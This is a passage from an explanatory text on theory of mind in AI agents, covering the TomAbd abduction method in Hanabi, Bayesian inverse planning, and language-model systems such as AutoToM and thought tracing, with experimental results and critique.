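Human players make the same sort of inference. The H-Group, a community of online players, agrees on conventions before each game so that members can understand each other's moves. One convention is to give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play, which rules out a red 1, 2 or 3 in Cathy's case. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, players who warn someone not to discard a 5 must do so by naming its number. A colour hint therefore rules out the 5 as well, leaving the 4.

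### How a TomAbd agent interprets the hint

Cathy's belief base contains what she sees, such as Bob's cards and the height of each stack, together with several kinds of rule. Here is one of each kind, slightly simplified. The last is an invented rule for giving hints, in the form that TomAbd uses:

```
playable(C,R) :- stack(C,N), R = N+1.
imp :- has_colour(P,S,C1), has_colour(P,S,C2), C1 \== C2.
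believes(A, has_colour(P,S,C)) :- has_colour(P,S,C), A \== P.
abducible(has_rank(P,S,R)) :- player(P), slot(S), rank(R),
      not ~has_rank(P,S,R).
action(A, hint(P,C)) :- has_colour(P,S,C), has_rank(P,S,R),
      playable(C,R), A \== P.
```

The first line defines a playable card as one a step above its stack. The second is an integrity constraint that the card in slot S of player P's hand cannot have two colours. In TomAbd, such a constraint is a rule with the conclusion `imp`, for "impossible". The third line means that players know the colours of everyone's cards but their own. The fourth lets an agent assume that a card has a certain rank unless it knows otherwise. The last lets a player hint at the colour of somebody else's playable card.

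When Alice gives the hint, Cathy goes through five steps.

1. *Adopt the actor's viewpoint.* Cathy saves a copy of her belief base and replaces the contents with what she can derive about Alice's beliefs. This includes Bob's cards, the stacks and the colour of her own rightmost card, which the hint has just revealed. It leaves out Alice's cards, which Alice cannot see, and the rank of Cathy's card, which Cathy does not know.
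2. *Abduce.* Working from this temporary base, she tries to prove `action(alice, hint(cathy, red))`. The colour is there, and she can prove that a red 4 is playable. She cannot prove that her card is a 4, but this is an abducible, so she assumes it. If there were other ways to complete the proof, she would collect those too.
3. *Check from the actor's viewpoint.* She discards any explanation that would let her derive `imp`.
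4. *Return and check again.* She restores her own belief base, removes from each explanation whatever she already knows, and discards any explanation that is impossible given everything she knows. The red 4 survives.
5. *Store the result.* She adds a new constraint, `imp :- ~has_rank(cathy,5,4)`. It is impossible that the card in slot 5 is not a 4.

Bob also hears the hint, but he learns nothing about the cards from it. He can see the red 4 and knows that Alice can too, so he can prove her action without assuming anything.

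The second check is useful when the observer can see something that the actor cannot. Suppose Alice plays her second card and Bob tries to explain why. Reasoning from her viewpoint, he can infer only that she thinks the card is playable, so it could be a blue 3, a white 3 or a red 4. From his own viewpoint, he sees that it is a white 3 and discards the other two possibilities. He learns nothing new about the card, but he does learn what Alice believed about it. TomAbd therefore returns two results, one revised from the actor's viewpoint and one from the observer's. It stores the first inside a `believes(alice, ...)` entry, so that Bob can use it the next time he adopts her viewpoint.

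The agent stores explanations as constraints because there may be several. If a hint could mean that a card is blue or white, the agent cannot add either colour to its belief base as a fact. It can add the constraint that the card is not both non-blue and non-white, which is equivalent to "blue or white".

In *Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information*, Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) describe an earlier version of the revision step in which the agent drops any explanation with nothing left in it after trimming. This can go wrong when there are two or more explanations. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler would each explain the wet grass, and the agent already knows that it rained. Trimming empties the rain explanation, so the agent drops it, stores the only one left, and wrongly concludes that the sprinkler was on. If the agent already knows that any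 of the explanations is true, it should store nothing. The problem may rarely arise in Hanabi, where the rival explanations are often different identities for the same card, so knowing one rules out the rest.

The abduction step also does not use information about the moves Alice passed up. If players would rather play a card they know is playable than give a hint, Cathy could infer from Alice's hint that Alice knew of no playable card in her own hand. TomAbd's rules have priorities, but the proof in the second step uses only the conditions of the rule that matches the action. For Cathy to draw the conclusion about Alice's hand, a programmer would have to add "and no better move is available" to those conditions.

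### From Alice's belief to the card itself

When Cathy returns to her own viewpoint and keeps the explanation, she is relying on the premise that Alice is right about the card. In the 2022 version, Montes and colleagues made this premise a law of the system by working with knowledge instead of belief. With K_i for "i knows that", they assume

K_i K_j φ → K_i φ.

If Cathy knows that Alice knows something, then Cathy knows it too. This inference holds for knowledge because nobody can know something false. The justification is the assumption that every player perceives the game correctly, has a complete list of the features a game can have, and follows a strategy that the whole team knows.

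They also required any rule about what another agent knows to include the fact itself as a condition. An agent could therefore never use these rules to attribute to another agent a belief it did not share, so it would fail the Sally-Anne test. Montes's later version uses `believes`, which allows for false beliefs, but its rule about seeing other players' cards still includes the fact as a condition.

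A developer does not have to accept the premise every time. TomAbd's main function returns explanations without adding them to the belief base, so an agent could first consider how much it trusts the actor. In the Hanabi experiment, the players added the explanations immediately.

In the released library, which AI4Europe's *TomAbd* documents, the agent interprets an action only when a function is called, and the programmer decides when to call it. The Hanabi players announce each action before carrying it out, and the announcement triggers the call. They therefore never have to recognise an action from raw observation, a harder problem that a robot watching a person would face.

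### Dropping explanations and acting on them

An explanation becomes redundant when the agent learns the same thing directly. Once Cathy plays the card and sees that it is a red 4, she no longer needs the constraint. TomAbd checks for this whenever new percepts arrive. For each stored explanation, the agent adopts the viewpoint from which it formed the explanation, and drops the explanation if its other beliefs at that viewpoint now let it derive the same thing. This update is the only part of TomAbd that runs automatically in the sensing step.

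Stored explanations affect what the agent does by reducing the number of possibilities it has to consider. Montes gives an example in which Alice knows that her second card is a 3 but not which of the five colours it is. She has inferred from another player's earlier move that it is blue or white. The blue and white stacks both stand at 2, so she plays the card because it is playable either way.

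The default procedure goes through the agent's action rules in order of priority. When a rule depends on something the agent doesn't know, the agent tries every value its constraints allow and works out what it should do in each case. It acts only if the answer is always the same. An agent that cannot choose between two explanations can therefore still act when both lead to the same action.

This policy is very cautious. The agent does not weigh the cases by probability, so it treats a card that is playable in nineteen cases out of twenty the same as one that is playable in only one. If no rule gives a single answer, the procedure returns nothing, and the programmer must supply a default action such as discarding a card. Developers can replace the procedure with a probabilistic one, but Montes did not test any.

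### The experiment

Montes ran 500 games for each team size from two to five, once with the abduction function on and once with it off. Both runs of a game used the same random seed, so the deck order was the same. All players were TomAbd agents that used only first-order theory of mind and had the same action rules, based on the H-Group's introductory conventions. The table gives the average score, its standard deviation, and the average number of points per hint.

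| Players | Score, abduction off | Score, abduction on | Gain | Points per hint, off | Points per hint, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.57 ± 2.93 | 18.61 ± 5.92 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 12.52 ± 1.56 | 17.97 ± 1.94 | 45% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11.23 ± 1.36 | 16.50 ± 1.61 | 49% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9.23 ± 1.30 | 14.42 ± 1.37 | 59% | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The differences are statistically significant for every team size. A team that needed two hints per card played would score 0.5 points per hint. Teams scored above 0.5 in more than three-quarters of games with abduction on, and below 0.5 in about three-quarters of games with it off.

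The percentage gain rises with team size, but mainly because the scores without abduction fall. The gain in points is about 4 for two players and between 5.2 and 5.5 for the larger teams.

In two-player games, abduction doubled the standard deviation of the scores, to 5.92. Montes reports that all the scores passed a test for normality, but a normal distribution with the reported average and standard deviation would put about one game in seven above the maximum score of 25. More likely, most games went well and a few scored very low. If 7% of the games had scored zero and the rest had averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 3, the overall figures would be almost exactly those in the table. Montes does not discuss this, so it is unclear whether abduction sometimes led players to lose all their lives. With 500 pairs of games, the conclusion that the average rose does not depend much on the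 shape of the distribution.

The extra reasoning was fast enough to be practical. Each call to the abduction function took hundreds of milliseconds, and longer in larger teams, where players have more cards to consider. In a two-player game, an agent holds ten facts about the colours and ranks of the other player's cards, and in a five-player game it holds 32 about everyone else's. Updating stored explanations was about a hundred times faster, partly because no player ever had more than three to check.

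### Measuring what the players learned

Montes also measured how much closer abduction brought players to the truth about their own cards. At any point, a player can assign a probability to each of the 25 combinations of colour and rank. The distance to the truth is

−log₂₅ P(true card).

The distance is 0 if the player is certain of the right answer and 1 if all 25 combinations seem equally likely. Based only on the literal content of Alice's hint, Cathy gives the red 4 a probability of 2/7, which is a distance of about 0.39. Once she has reasoned about why Alice gave the hint, the distance is 0.

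On average, abduction reduced the distance by 85% in two-player games and by 91% in five-player games. For a player who, like Cathy, started by giving the true card a probability of 0.29, an 85% reduction would raise that probability to about 0.83.

A second measurement compares two sources of information over a whole game. Explicit information is what players learn from hints taken literally and from cards as they appear, and implicit information is what abduction adds. Implicit information made up only 15% of the total in two-player games and 19% in five-player games. These low shares are hard to reconcile with the first measurement's cut of 85% or more unless that measurement covers only the cards an explanation was about. It presumably does, since most hints concern one or two cards.

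Montes then estimated how much of the score came from implicit information. Montes assumed that explicit information yielded the same number of points per unit in a game with abduction as in the matching game without it, and attributed the remaining points to implicit information. For example, suppose a team receives 20 units of explicit information in each game and scores 10 points without abduction and 15 with it. In the game with abduction, 10 points are attributed to explicit information and the other 5, a third of the score, to abduction.

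| Players | Implicit share of information | Share of score credited to it | Score gain as a share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.15% | 27.80% | 22% |
| 3 | 15.51% | 30.55% | 30% |
| 4 | 18.79% | 32.24% | 32% |
| 5 | 19.40% | 38.37% | 36% |

Implicit information thus accounted for a share of the points nearly twice as large as its share of the information. The last column, which is calculated from the average scores, shows that the estimate adds little for teams of three or more, because it is almost the same as the increase in score expressed in another way. It is still useful to know that a small amount of information produced a lot of points. This happened because the conventions call for hints about cards that can be played, so the implicit part of a hint is often exactly what the receiver needs for the next move.

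### How much credit abduction deserves

The comparison overstates the benefit of abduction because both teams used the same action rules. Those rules came from conventions that human players designed for receivers who infer more than a hint's literal content. Without abduction, the team still gives hints according to these conventions but interprets them literally. A fairer comparison would use a team without abduction whose rules were written for literal hints. That team would probably score higher than the teams in the "off" column, but how much higher is unknown.

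A programmer could also get Cathy to play her red 4 without theory of mind, by adding the rule "if someone gives you a colour hint about a single card, assume it is playable". Many Hanabi programs contain rules like this. TomAbd's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to write rules for interpreting hints. The receiver works out what a hint means from the rules for giving hints, so if the designer changes those rules, the interpretation changes too. The same code would also work in other domains, given suitable rules.

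The scores were modest even by 2023 standards. Montes reports that programs with hand-written rules struggled to average more than 20 points, while programs that learned the game by trial and error routinely averaged around 23. The best combined learning with pre-coded rules and averaged 24.6. Montes wanted to test a general method with a simple strategy, and left out more advanced conventions that would probably have raised the scores.

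All of these players had teammates who followed the same strategy. Abduction is most reliable in such a team, because the rules the observer attributes to the actor are the ones the actor follows.

### Choosing a hint for how the other player will read it

Alice also reasons about Cathy's mind. Her hint works only because she can expect Cathy to draw the right conclusion, and Montes and colleagues describe her as giving it in the hope that Cathy will understand. Like the car dealer and the firefighting agent, Alice chooses an action for its effect on someone else's beliefs, but here she wants Cathy to make an abduction. Alice uses her model of Cathy to choose the hint, and Cathy uses her model of Alice to learn from it.

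In the experiment, Alice followed a rule for giving hints instead of doing this reasoning herself. The people who devised the conventions had already thought about how receivers would interpret them. But TomAbd contains what an agent would need to do the reasoning alone. Its main function takes an observer viewpoint as an input, which was always empty in the experiment, so the agent observed from its own position. If Alice sets the viewpoint to [Cathy], the function works out how Cathy would explain Alice's action, which takes second-order theory of mind.

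Suppose Cathy holds a red 4 and a blue 4, and only the red stack is at 3. Alice could say "red" or "four", and she simulates Cathy's response to each.

- *"Red"* points to one card. Cathy would conclude that it is the red 4, and she would play it.
- *"Four"* points to two cards. Cathy would conclude that one of them is the red 4, but not which. One possibility calls for playing the first card and the other for playing the second, so under the cautious policy she would play neither.

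Alice therefore says "red". Both hints are true and would lead Cathy to a true conclusion, but only "red" would get her to make the play. If Cathy's red card were the 5, the same simulation would show that "red" leads her to a false conclusion, so Alice should say something else.

This would take much longer than following a rule. In a five-player game, each of the four others has at most four colours and four ranks in hand, so Alice may have to consider up to 32 hints. If each simulation took 300 milliseconds, she would need nearly ten seconds for every move, and probably more because the simulations are of a higher order.

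Second-order reasoning would also help Bob. He learned nothing about the cards from Alice's hint, but by running the function from Cathy's viewpoint he could find out that she now believes she has a red 4, and so avoid wasting a token on telling her. Montes left higher orders for later work, including whether the benefits level off at some depth, as they did in de Weerd and colleagues' negotiations.

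### When the actor is mistaken or insincere

Suppose Alice misreads a red 1 as a red 4 and gives the hint. Cathy correctly infers that Alice believes the card is a red 4, then wrongly infers that it is one. She plays it and the team loses a life. Because TomAbd computes separate results for the actor's viewpoint and the observer's, a more careful agent could keep the conclusion about Alice's belief and treat the one about the card as doubtful.

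Cathy can also misjudge what Alice believes about the stacks, which makes both conclusions wrong. If the red stack is at 3 but Alice thinks it has reached 4 and hints at a red 5, Cathy will assume that Alice knows the stack is at 3. She then wrongly infers that Alice believes the card is a 4. The error is in step 1, where Cathy builds Alice's viewpoint, so taking more care in the later steps will not reveal it.

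Human players can recover from a misleading hint. H-Group's *Part 1*, a page on the order in which to play 1s, mentions the "fix clue", a hint that repairs an earlier one that broke a convention. If Alice has wrongly led Cathy to expect a red 4, Bob can prevent the loss of a life by telling Cathy that the card is a 1.

TomAbd's default settings would handle this correction poorly. Cathy has stored the constraint that her card must be a 4, and now she knows that it is a 1. Montes intends the update to remove explanations that are redundant or no longer correct, but the default procedure removes only those that the agent can derive from its other beliefs, so a contradicted explanation stays. Cathy can then derive `imp` whatever else she assumes, so she will reject every new explanation as impossible and find no acceptable case when she chooses an action. Dropping any abduced constraint that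 conflicts with a percept would fix this, and it should not be hard to add because developers can replace the update function. The problem would not normally arise in the experiment, where nobody misread a card.

Hanabi players have no reason to deceive each other, since they share one score, and the rules forbid false hints. But a player who wanted the team to lose could do a lot of damage with true hints. For example, a saboteur who sees that Cathy's red card is the 5 could tell her that it is red. If Cathy wrongly infers that it is the red 4, she plays it onto a stack that is not ready for it. The team loses a life and can never complete the red stack, because there is only one red 5. Like the car dealer who truthfully mentions an inspection, the saboteur relies on the listener to draw a false conclusion.

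An agent could guard against this by adding explanations to its beliefs only if it trusts the actor enough. Trust alone is a crude test because, as with the sceptical car buyer, it is better to consider what the other person stands to gain. TomAbd would need to let the observer assume goals as well as beliefs, so that it could weigh "she wants us to lose" against "she sees a red 4". Montes suggests extending the model to other mental states but has not done so.

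### Language models and unfamiliar teammates

Researchers have tested large language models on Hanabi since 2023. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, with ten games at each team size from two to five. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The best models averaged between 15 and 18 points when the prompt included a list of what each card could still be. Grok 3 Mini, for example, scored 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games, about the same as the TomAbd teams' 17.97 and 16.50. The comparison is rough because Ramesh and colleagues let a team that lost all its lives keep its points, whereas Montes gave it zero, and because the language models had no agreed rules for giving hints. Specialised programs were still ahead. R3D2, a learning program that handles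 teams of different sizes, scored at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. Experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23.

Language models also had trouble remembering what everyone knew. In a harder version of the test, Ramesh and colleagues withheld the list of possibilities and made each model keep its own notes from turn to turn. The average scores of the four models they tested fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points. A BDI agent doesn't have this problem, because its belief base keeps an exact record. But somebody has to write the agent's rules, while the language models played from a description of the game.

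A player may score well because it understood its teammates or simply because it is good at counting cards. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) therefore separately measures how well language models infer the reasons behind others' moves, and compares this with their game scores. A TomAbd agent does not need a separate test of this kind, because anyone can read its explanations in its belief base.

Ramesh and colleagues report that learning programs with near-perfect scores when playing with copies of themselves did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Such programs develop conventions that make sense only to a partner who went through the same training. Montes cites a study by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues that paired people with learning programs and with programs that follow hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people found the rule-based programs more reliable and predictable,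 and more often felt confused and frustrated by the learning programs.

Different language models may play together more easily. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 with copies of itself, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, and a single Grok player raised the score of a five-player team by about 1.7 points. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because it concerns one pair of models. It also does not show that the models understood each other's hints, because a stronger player would improve the team somewhat just by playing its own turns better.

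TomAbd has not been tested with teammates who have no agreed strategy, and its assumptions exclude them. In *Engineering Socially-Oriented Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, where she summarises her research plans, Montes lists such teams as the most ambitious extension. Suppose a newcomer uses colour hints to warn people not to discard a valuable card. He sees Cathy's red 5 and says "red", meaning "keep this", but Cathy plays it. He can see the card, and he is neither mistaken nor insincere, but the result is as bad as if he had misled her on purpose.

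Good human players treat conventions as flexible, even among friends. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, writes from experience that in harder variants of the game, players cannot follow existing conventions too rigidly. When a hint makes no sense under the usual rules, they can ask what else the other player might have meant. To do the same, Cathy would have to consider several sets of rules that the newcomer might be following and use his earlier moves to judge which one fits.

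## Inferring mental states when the other agent's rules are unknown

Cathy misread the newcomer's hint because she did not know his rules. Mental state abduction and TomAbd both depend on knowing the other agent's rules, and neither ranks the explanations when several fit. Bayesian methods rank them by probability, and can replace the missing rules with the assumption that people pursue their goals fairly sensibly. Researchers also use language models to generate guesses about what a person is thinking, so that a program can interpret situations its programmer did not foresee.

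### Weighing explanations

Ben, who sees Ann take her umbrella, can apply Bayes' rule:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable Ben thought a belief and goal were before Ann acted. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable her action would be if she had that belief and goal. Ben multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

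Leaving Ann's goal aside, suppose Ben starts with a probability of 0.3 that she believes it is raining. He thinks she takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 if she believes this and 0.1 if she does not.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann believes it is raining | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79 |
| She does not | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21 |

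Abduction would give Ben the explanation "she believes it is raining" and, if he knew of such a plan, "she is returning the umbrella to a friend", but no way to rank them. With Bayes' rule, he can calculate how much more likely one is than the other, taking into account the season as well as the umbrella. In a drought, when the prior probability that she believes it is raining is 0.05, seeing her with the umbrella raises it to only 0.32.

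Ben can also learn from what Ann does not do, which he could not do with mental state abduction. If she leaves without the umbrella, the probability that she believes it is raining falls to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05.

To use Bayes' rule, however, Ben needs probabilities and a list of hypotheses that includes the right one. When the character at the mall fed the pigeons, the logical program found no explanation, which showed that its rules were incomplete. Bayes' rule would still produce probabilities that add up to 1, even if feeding pigeons were a one-in-a-million act under every hypothesis, because it divides by the total probability of the act. Ben would notice the problem only if he checked that total before dividing by it.

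### Costs and preferences in place of plan rules

Ben could estimate his likelihoods by counting how often Ann has taken the umbrella on wet and dry days, but he needs another source for someone he has never met. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people assume an actor plans sensibly and then reason backwards from the action to the actor's mental states. The observer needs only an idea of what the actor values and how burdensome each action is for them, not the actor's plan rules.

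For example, suppose carrying an umbrella costs Ann 1 unit of effort and walking through rain without one costs her 2. Taking the umbrella is better by 1 unit if she believes it is raining and worse by 1 unit if she believes it is dry. People do not always pick the better option, so these models usually make the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently the actor chooses the better option. With β = 2.2, Ann picks the better option about nine times as often as the worse one. This gives the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the table without a rule specifying when she takes an umbrella.

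*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared a model of this kind with human judgements. In the paper's main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one.

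Sixteen people watched animations like this. They judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. So they inferred both a false belief and a desire for something that never appeared on the screen.

For a single action, the model computes

An observer who doesn't know another agent's rules can still infer its mental states from its actions by using Bayes' rule with a general model of how agents perceive, form beliefs and act. If S is the state of the world, P is what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ are its beliefs before and after perceiving it, D is its desires, and A is its actions, then Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S). The first three factors on the right model how the agent chooses actions given its beliefs and desires, how it updates its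 beliefs, and how its perceptions depend on the world. The last is the observer's prior over the agent's initial beliefs, its desires and the state of the world.

Here S is the situation, P is what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, D is his desires and A is his action. The factors on the right-hand side, read from last to first, follow the observer's reasoning. The observer starts with a prior, works out what the student could see from where he stood and how that would change his beliefs, and then estimates how likely he would be to act as he did. The middle two factors correspond roughly to a BDI agent's sensing step, and the factor for his action to its deliberation step.

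In a second experiment, participants had to infer facts about the world. They could see a man walking but not the three food carts he was looking for. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, that the Afghan and Burmese carts might each be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. In one animation, he could see the north spot from the start, walked until he could see the west spot, then returned to the north.

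An observer can work out where every cart is. The north cart must be the Burmese one. If it were the Afghan cart, he would have stayed if it was open and not come back if it was closed. If it were the Colombian cart, his last choice, he would have checked the east before settling for it. The west cart must be the Afghan one, and closed, because if it were Colombian he would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east. Participants and the model both strongly favoured this arrangement. Like Cathy inferring that she held a red 4, they inferred something only the actor could see, but from his preferences rather than his rules.

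The table shows how closely the model and three simpler ones matched people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the actor already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

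The model based on movement alone did almost as well on beliefs, but Baker and colleagues had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 adjustable weights in one and 48 in the other. It also did much worse on everything else.

These figures show that people reason much as the model does. But an animated triangle has no desires, so the figures don't measure how accurately either would infer a real student's. The main analysis also left out five of the 78 animations because no sensible actor would have moved that way. Real people forget things and change their minds, and an observer that assumes good planning may attribute a simple mistake to an odd desire.

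### Agents that model each other's decisions

The student faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). He acts one step at a time, sees only part of his surroundings, and assigns probabilities to the rest. In an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, the agent is also uncertain about other agents' minds. In the notation of *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), agent i at level l has beliefs about the triple (s, b_{j,l−1}, g_j): the state of the world, agent j's beliefs one level down, and j's goal. The buyers and sellers in the fruit market reasoned in this nested way. PsychSim, David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella's tool for simulating social situations, is similar. Its agents choose actions by expected reward and model one another, including how others see them. These agents use theory of mind both to update their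 beliefs and to choose what to do. They work out the best action from probabilities and rewards instead of committing to plans from a library, so they are not BDI agents.

### AutoToM

All these models need a programmer to list in advance what the actor might believe and want. The cart experiment had only 24 possible worlds, counting which carts were open, but nobody could write such a list for every conversation or story. One alternative is to learn from examples. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict simulated agents' actions from their past behaviour. Another is to ask a language model, since its training text contains much about how people behave.

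Asking a language model directly what another agent believes or wants gives uneven results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly answered 77% of the questions in ToMi, a set of short stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test. It answered only 44% correctly in MMToM-QA, where the model must infer what a person searching a home for an object believes or wants.

AutoToM, the system Zhang and colleagues built, uses a language model for the parts that need general knowledge and Bayes' rule to combine them.

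1. The language model extracts the observable facts from the story, such as the situation, the actions and anything people say.
2. It proposes the fewest mental variables that the question seems to need, such as what a person saw and believed.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the program discards the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates each probability in the calculation, such as how likely a person with a certain belief and goal would be to act as she did. The program multiplies and adds these to get an answer.
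5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another mental variable or looks further back in the story, and repeats the calculation.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey then damages them, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM first considers only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes. Because the story doesn't make clear whether she saw the damage, AutoToM gives each answer a 50% probability. It then adds her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so Kavya probably believes they are fresh.

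To decide when to stop, the program gives each model a score:

U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty and equals 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. Kavya's first model has a complexity penalty of 0.04, which makes its score −0.733. This is below the program's minimum of −0.693, so the program continues.

AutoToM's threshold is low, since a model of the same size would pass once one of the two answers reached a probability of about 64%. The score also measures certainty rather than accuracy, and AutoToM adds a variable only if that raises the score. Suppose it were judging Ann's belief from her umbrella. Considering that she might want to return the umbrella to a friend would make the answer less certain, so AutoToM would leave that possibility out, even if it were true.

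Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, using GPT-4o as its language model. SimToM is a method of prompting GPT-4o to take the character's perspective before it answers. The last column of the table shows AutoToM's scores when people chose the mental variables for it. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | SimToM | AutoToM | AutoToM, variables chosen by people |
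|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 47.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 65.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

AutoToM's gain over GPT-4o alone is largest on MMToM-QA, where it has to interpret a long series of actions. On Hi-ToM, which tests higher orders of theory of mind, SimToM came within two points of AutoToM. AutoToM lost little by choosing its own variables. SymbolicToM, which tracks characters' beliefs explicitly and works only on stories like those in ToMi, scored 98.6% on ToMi, ten points above AutoToM. That is a substantial loss of accuracy for AutoToM if a program only has to handle stories of that kind.

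Later language models narrow the gap with AutoToM. According to Papernotes' *AutoToM*, a summary of the version published at a conference later in 2025, AutoToM averaged 82.4% and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 73.9%. o3-mini is a "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AutoToM led it by 8.5 points, compared with 19 for GPT-4o. Newer language models may well reduce the lead further.

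### Thought tracing

AutoToM starts from a question about someone's mental state. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces thought tracing, which follows one person through a story and keeps a running record of what that person might be thinking. It is modelled on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that tracks a changing situation with a small set of guesses.

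The language model divides the story into steps and works out what the person could perceive at each one. It writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts and revises them as the story goes on. Whenever the person acts, it rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1. If the model rates an action 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other three, the weights are 0.75 and about 0.08 each. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, and it rewords hypotheses that have become too similar. Finally, the language model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step.

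The formula that Kim and colleagues give for weighting hypotheses only approximates Bayes' rule. Strict Bayesian updating multiplies each new likelihood by the previous weight, so that evidence builds up. In their formula, a weight depends only on how well the hypothesis explains the latest action. Earlier evidence affects the weights only through the wording of the hypotheses and the choice of which ones to copy.

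Kim and colleagues gave a language model the finished record and the original story, then asked it questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, and for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 without tracing. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tracing | Tracing plus step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1 |
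|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded ToMi | 59.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 68.3 |
| BigToM | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| FANToM | 11.1 | 41.5 | 54.7 | 37.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 56.5 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Most of the gain on FANToM does not depend on tracing. GPT-4o scored 40.7% with step-by-step reasoning alone, almost the same as with tracing alone, and did better with both. On MMToM-QA, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 76.5% without tracing.

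Some of the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues counted against every system on BigToM were probably due to faults in the questions. Kim and colleagues found incoherent stories and wrong answers in the test, so they had 510 people answer a sample of 600 questions and kept the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. GPT-4o scored 98% on those, compared with 82% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Tracing helped with beliefs but not with goals. MMToM-QA asks about both, and all four of the language models tested improved on one and got worse on the other when Kim and colleagues added tracing alone:

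| Model | Beliefs, without tracing | Beliefs, with | Goals, without tracing | Goals, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 78.4 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 59.8 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

With about a hundred questions of each type, the smaller drops could be due to chance, but Kim and colleagues found a recurring error that explains the pattern. When someone repeatedly found an object and left it where it was, the models often inferred that the person was looking for that object. A planner would infer the opposite, because a man who wants a plate and finds one in the cupboard will probably take it. If he closes the cupboard and keeps searching, he probably wants something else. The weighing step should have corrected this error, but it depends on the same language model that produced it.

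The weighing step also made a fairly small difference on the reworded ToMi questions. GPT-4o lost 4.2 points when every hypothesis had equal weight, compared with 16.2 points when the program no longer worked out what the character could perceive. The other two models in the comparison showed the same pattern. In those stories, what a character saw nearly settles what she believes, so weighing the hypotheses adds little once the program has correctly worked out what she saw.

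Reasoning models made a different mistake. On the reworded ToMi stories, o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort correctly answered 99.5% of the questions about false beliefs but only 28.5% of the questions about true beliefs. It apparently attributed false beliefs even to characters who had seen everything. The Sally-Anne test would not reveal this mistake because Sally's belief is always false.

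### ToM-agent

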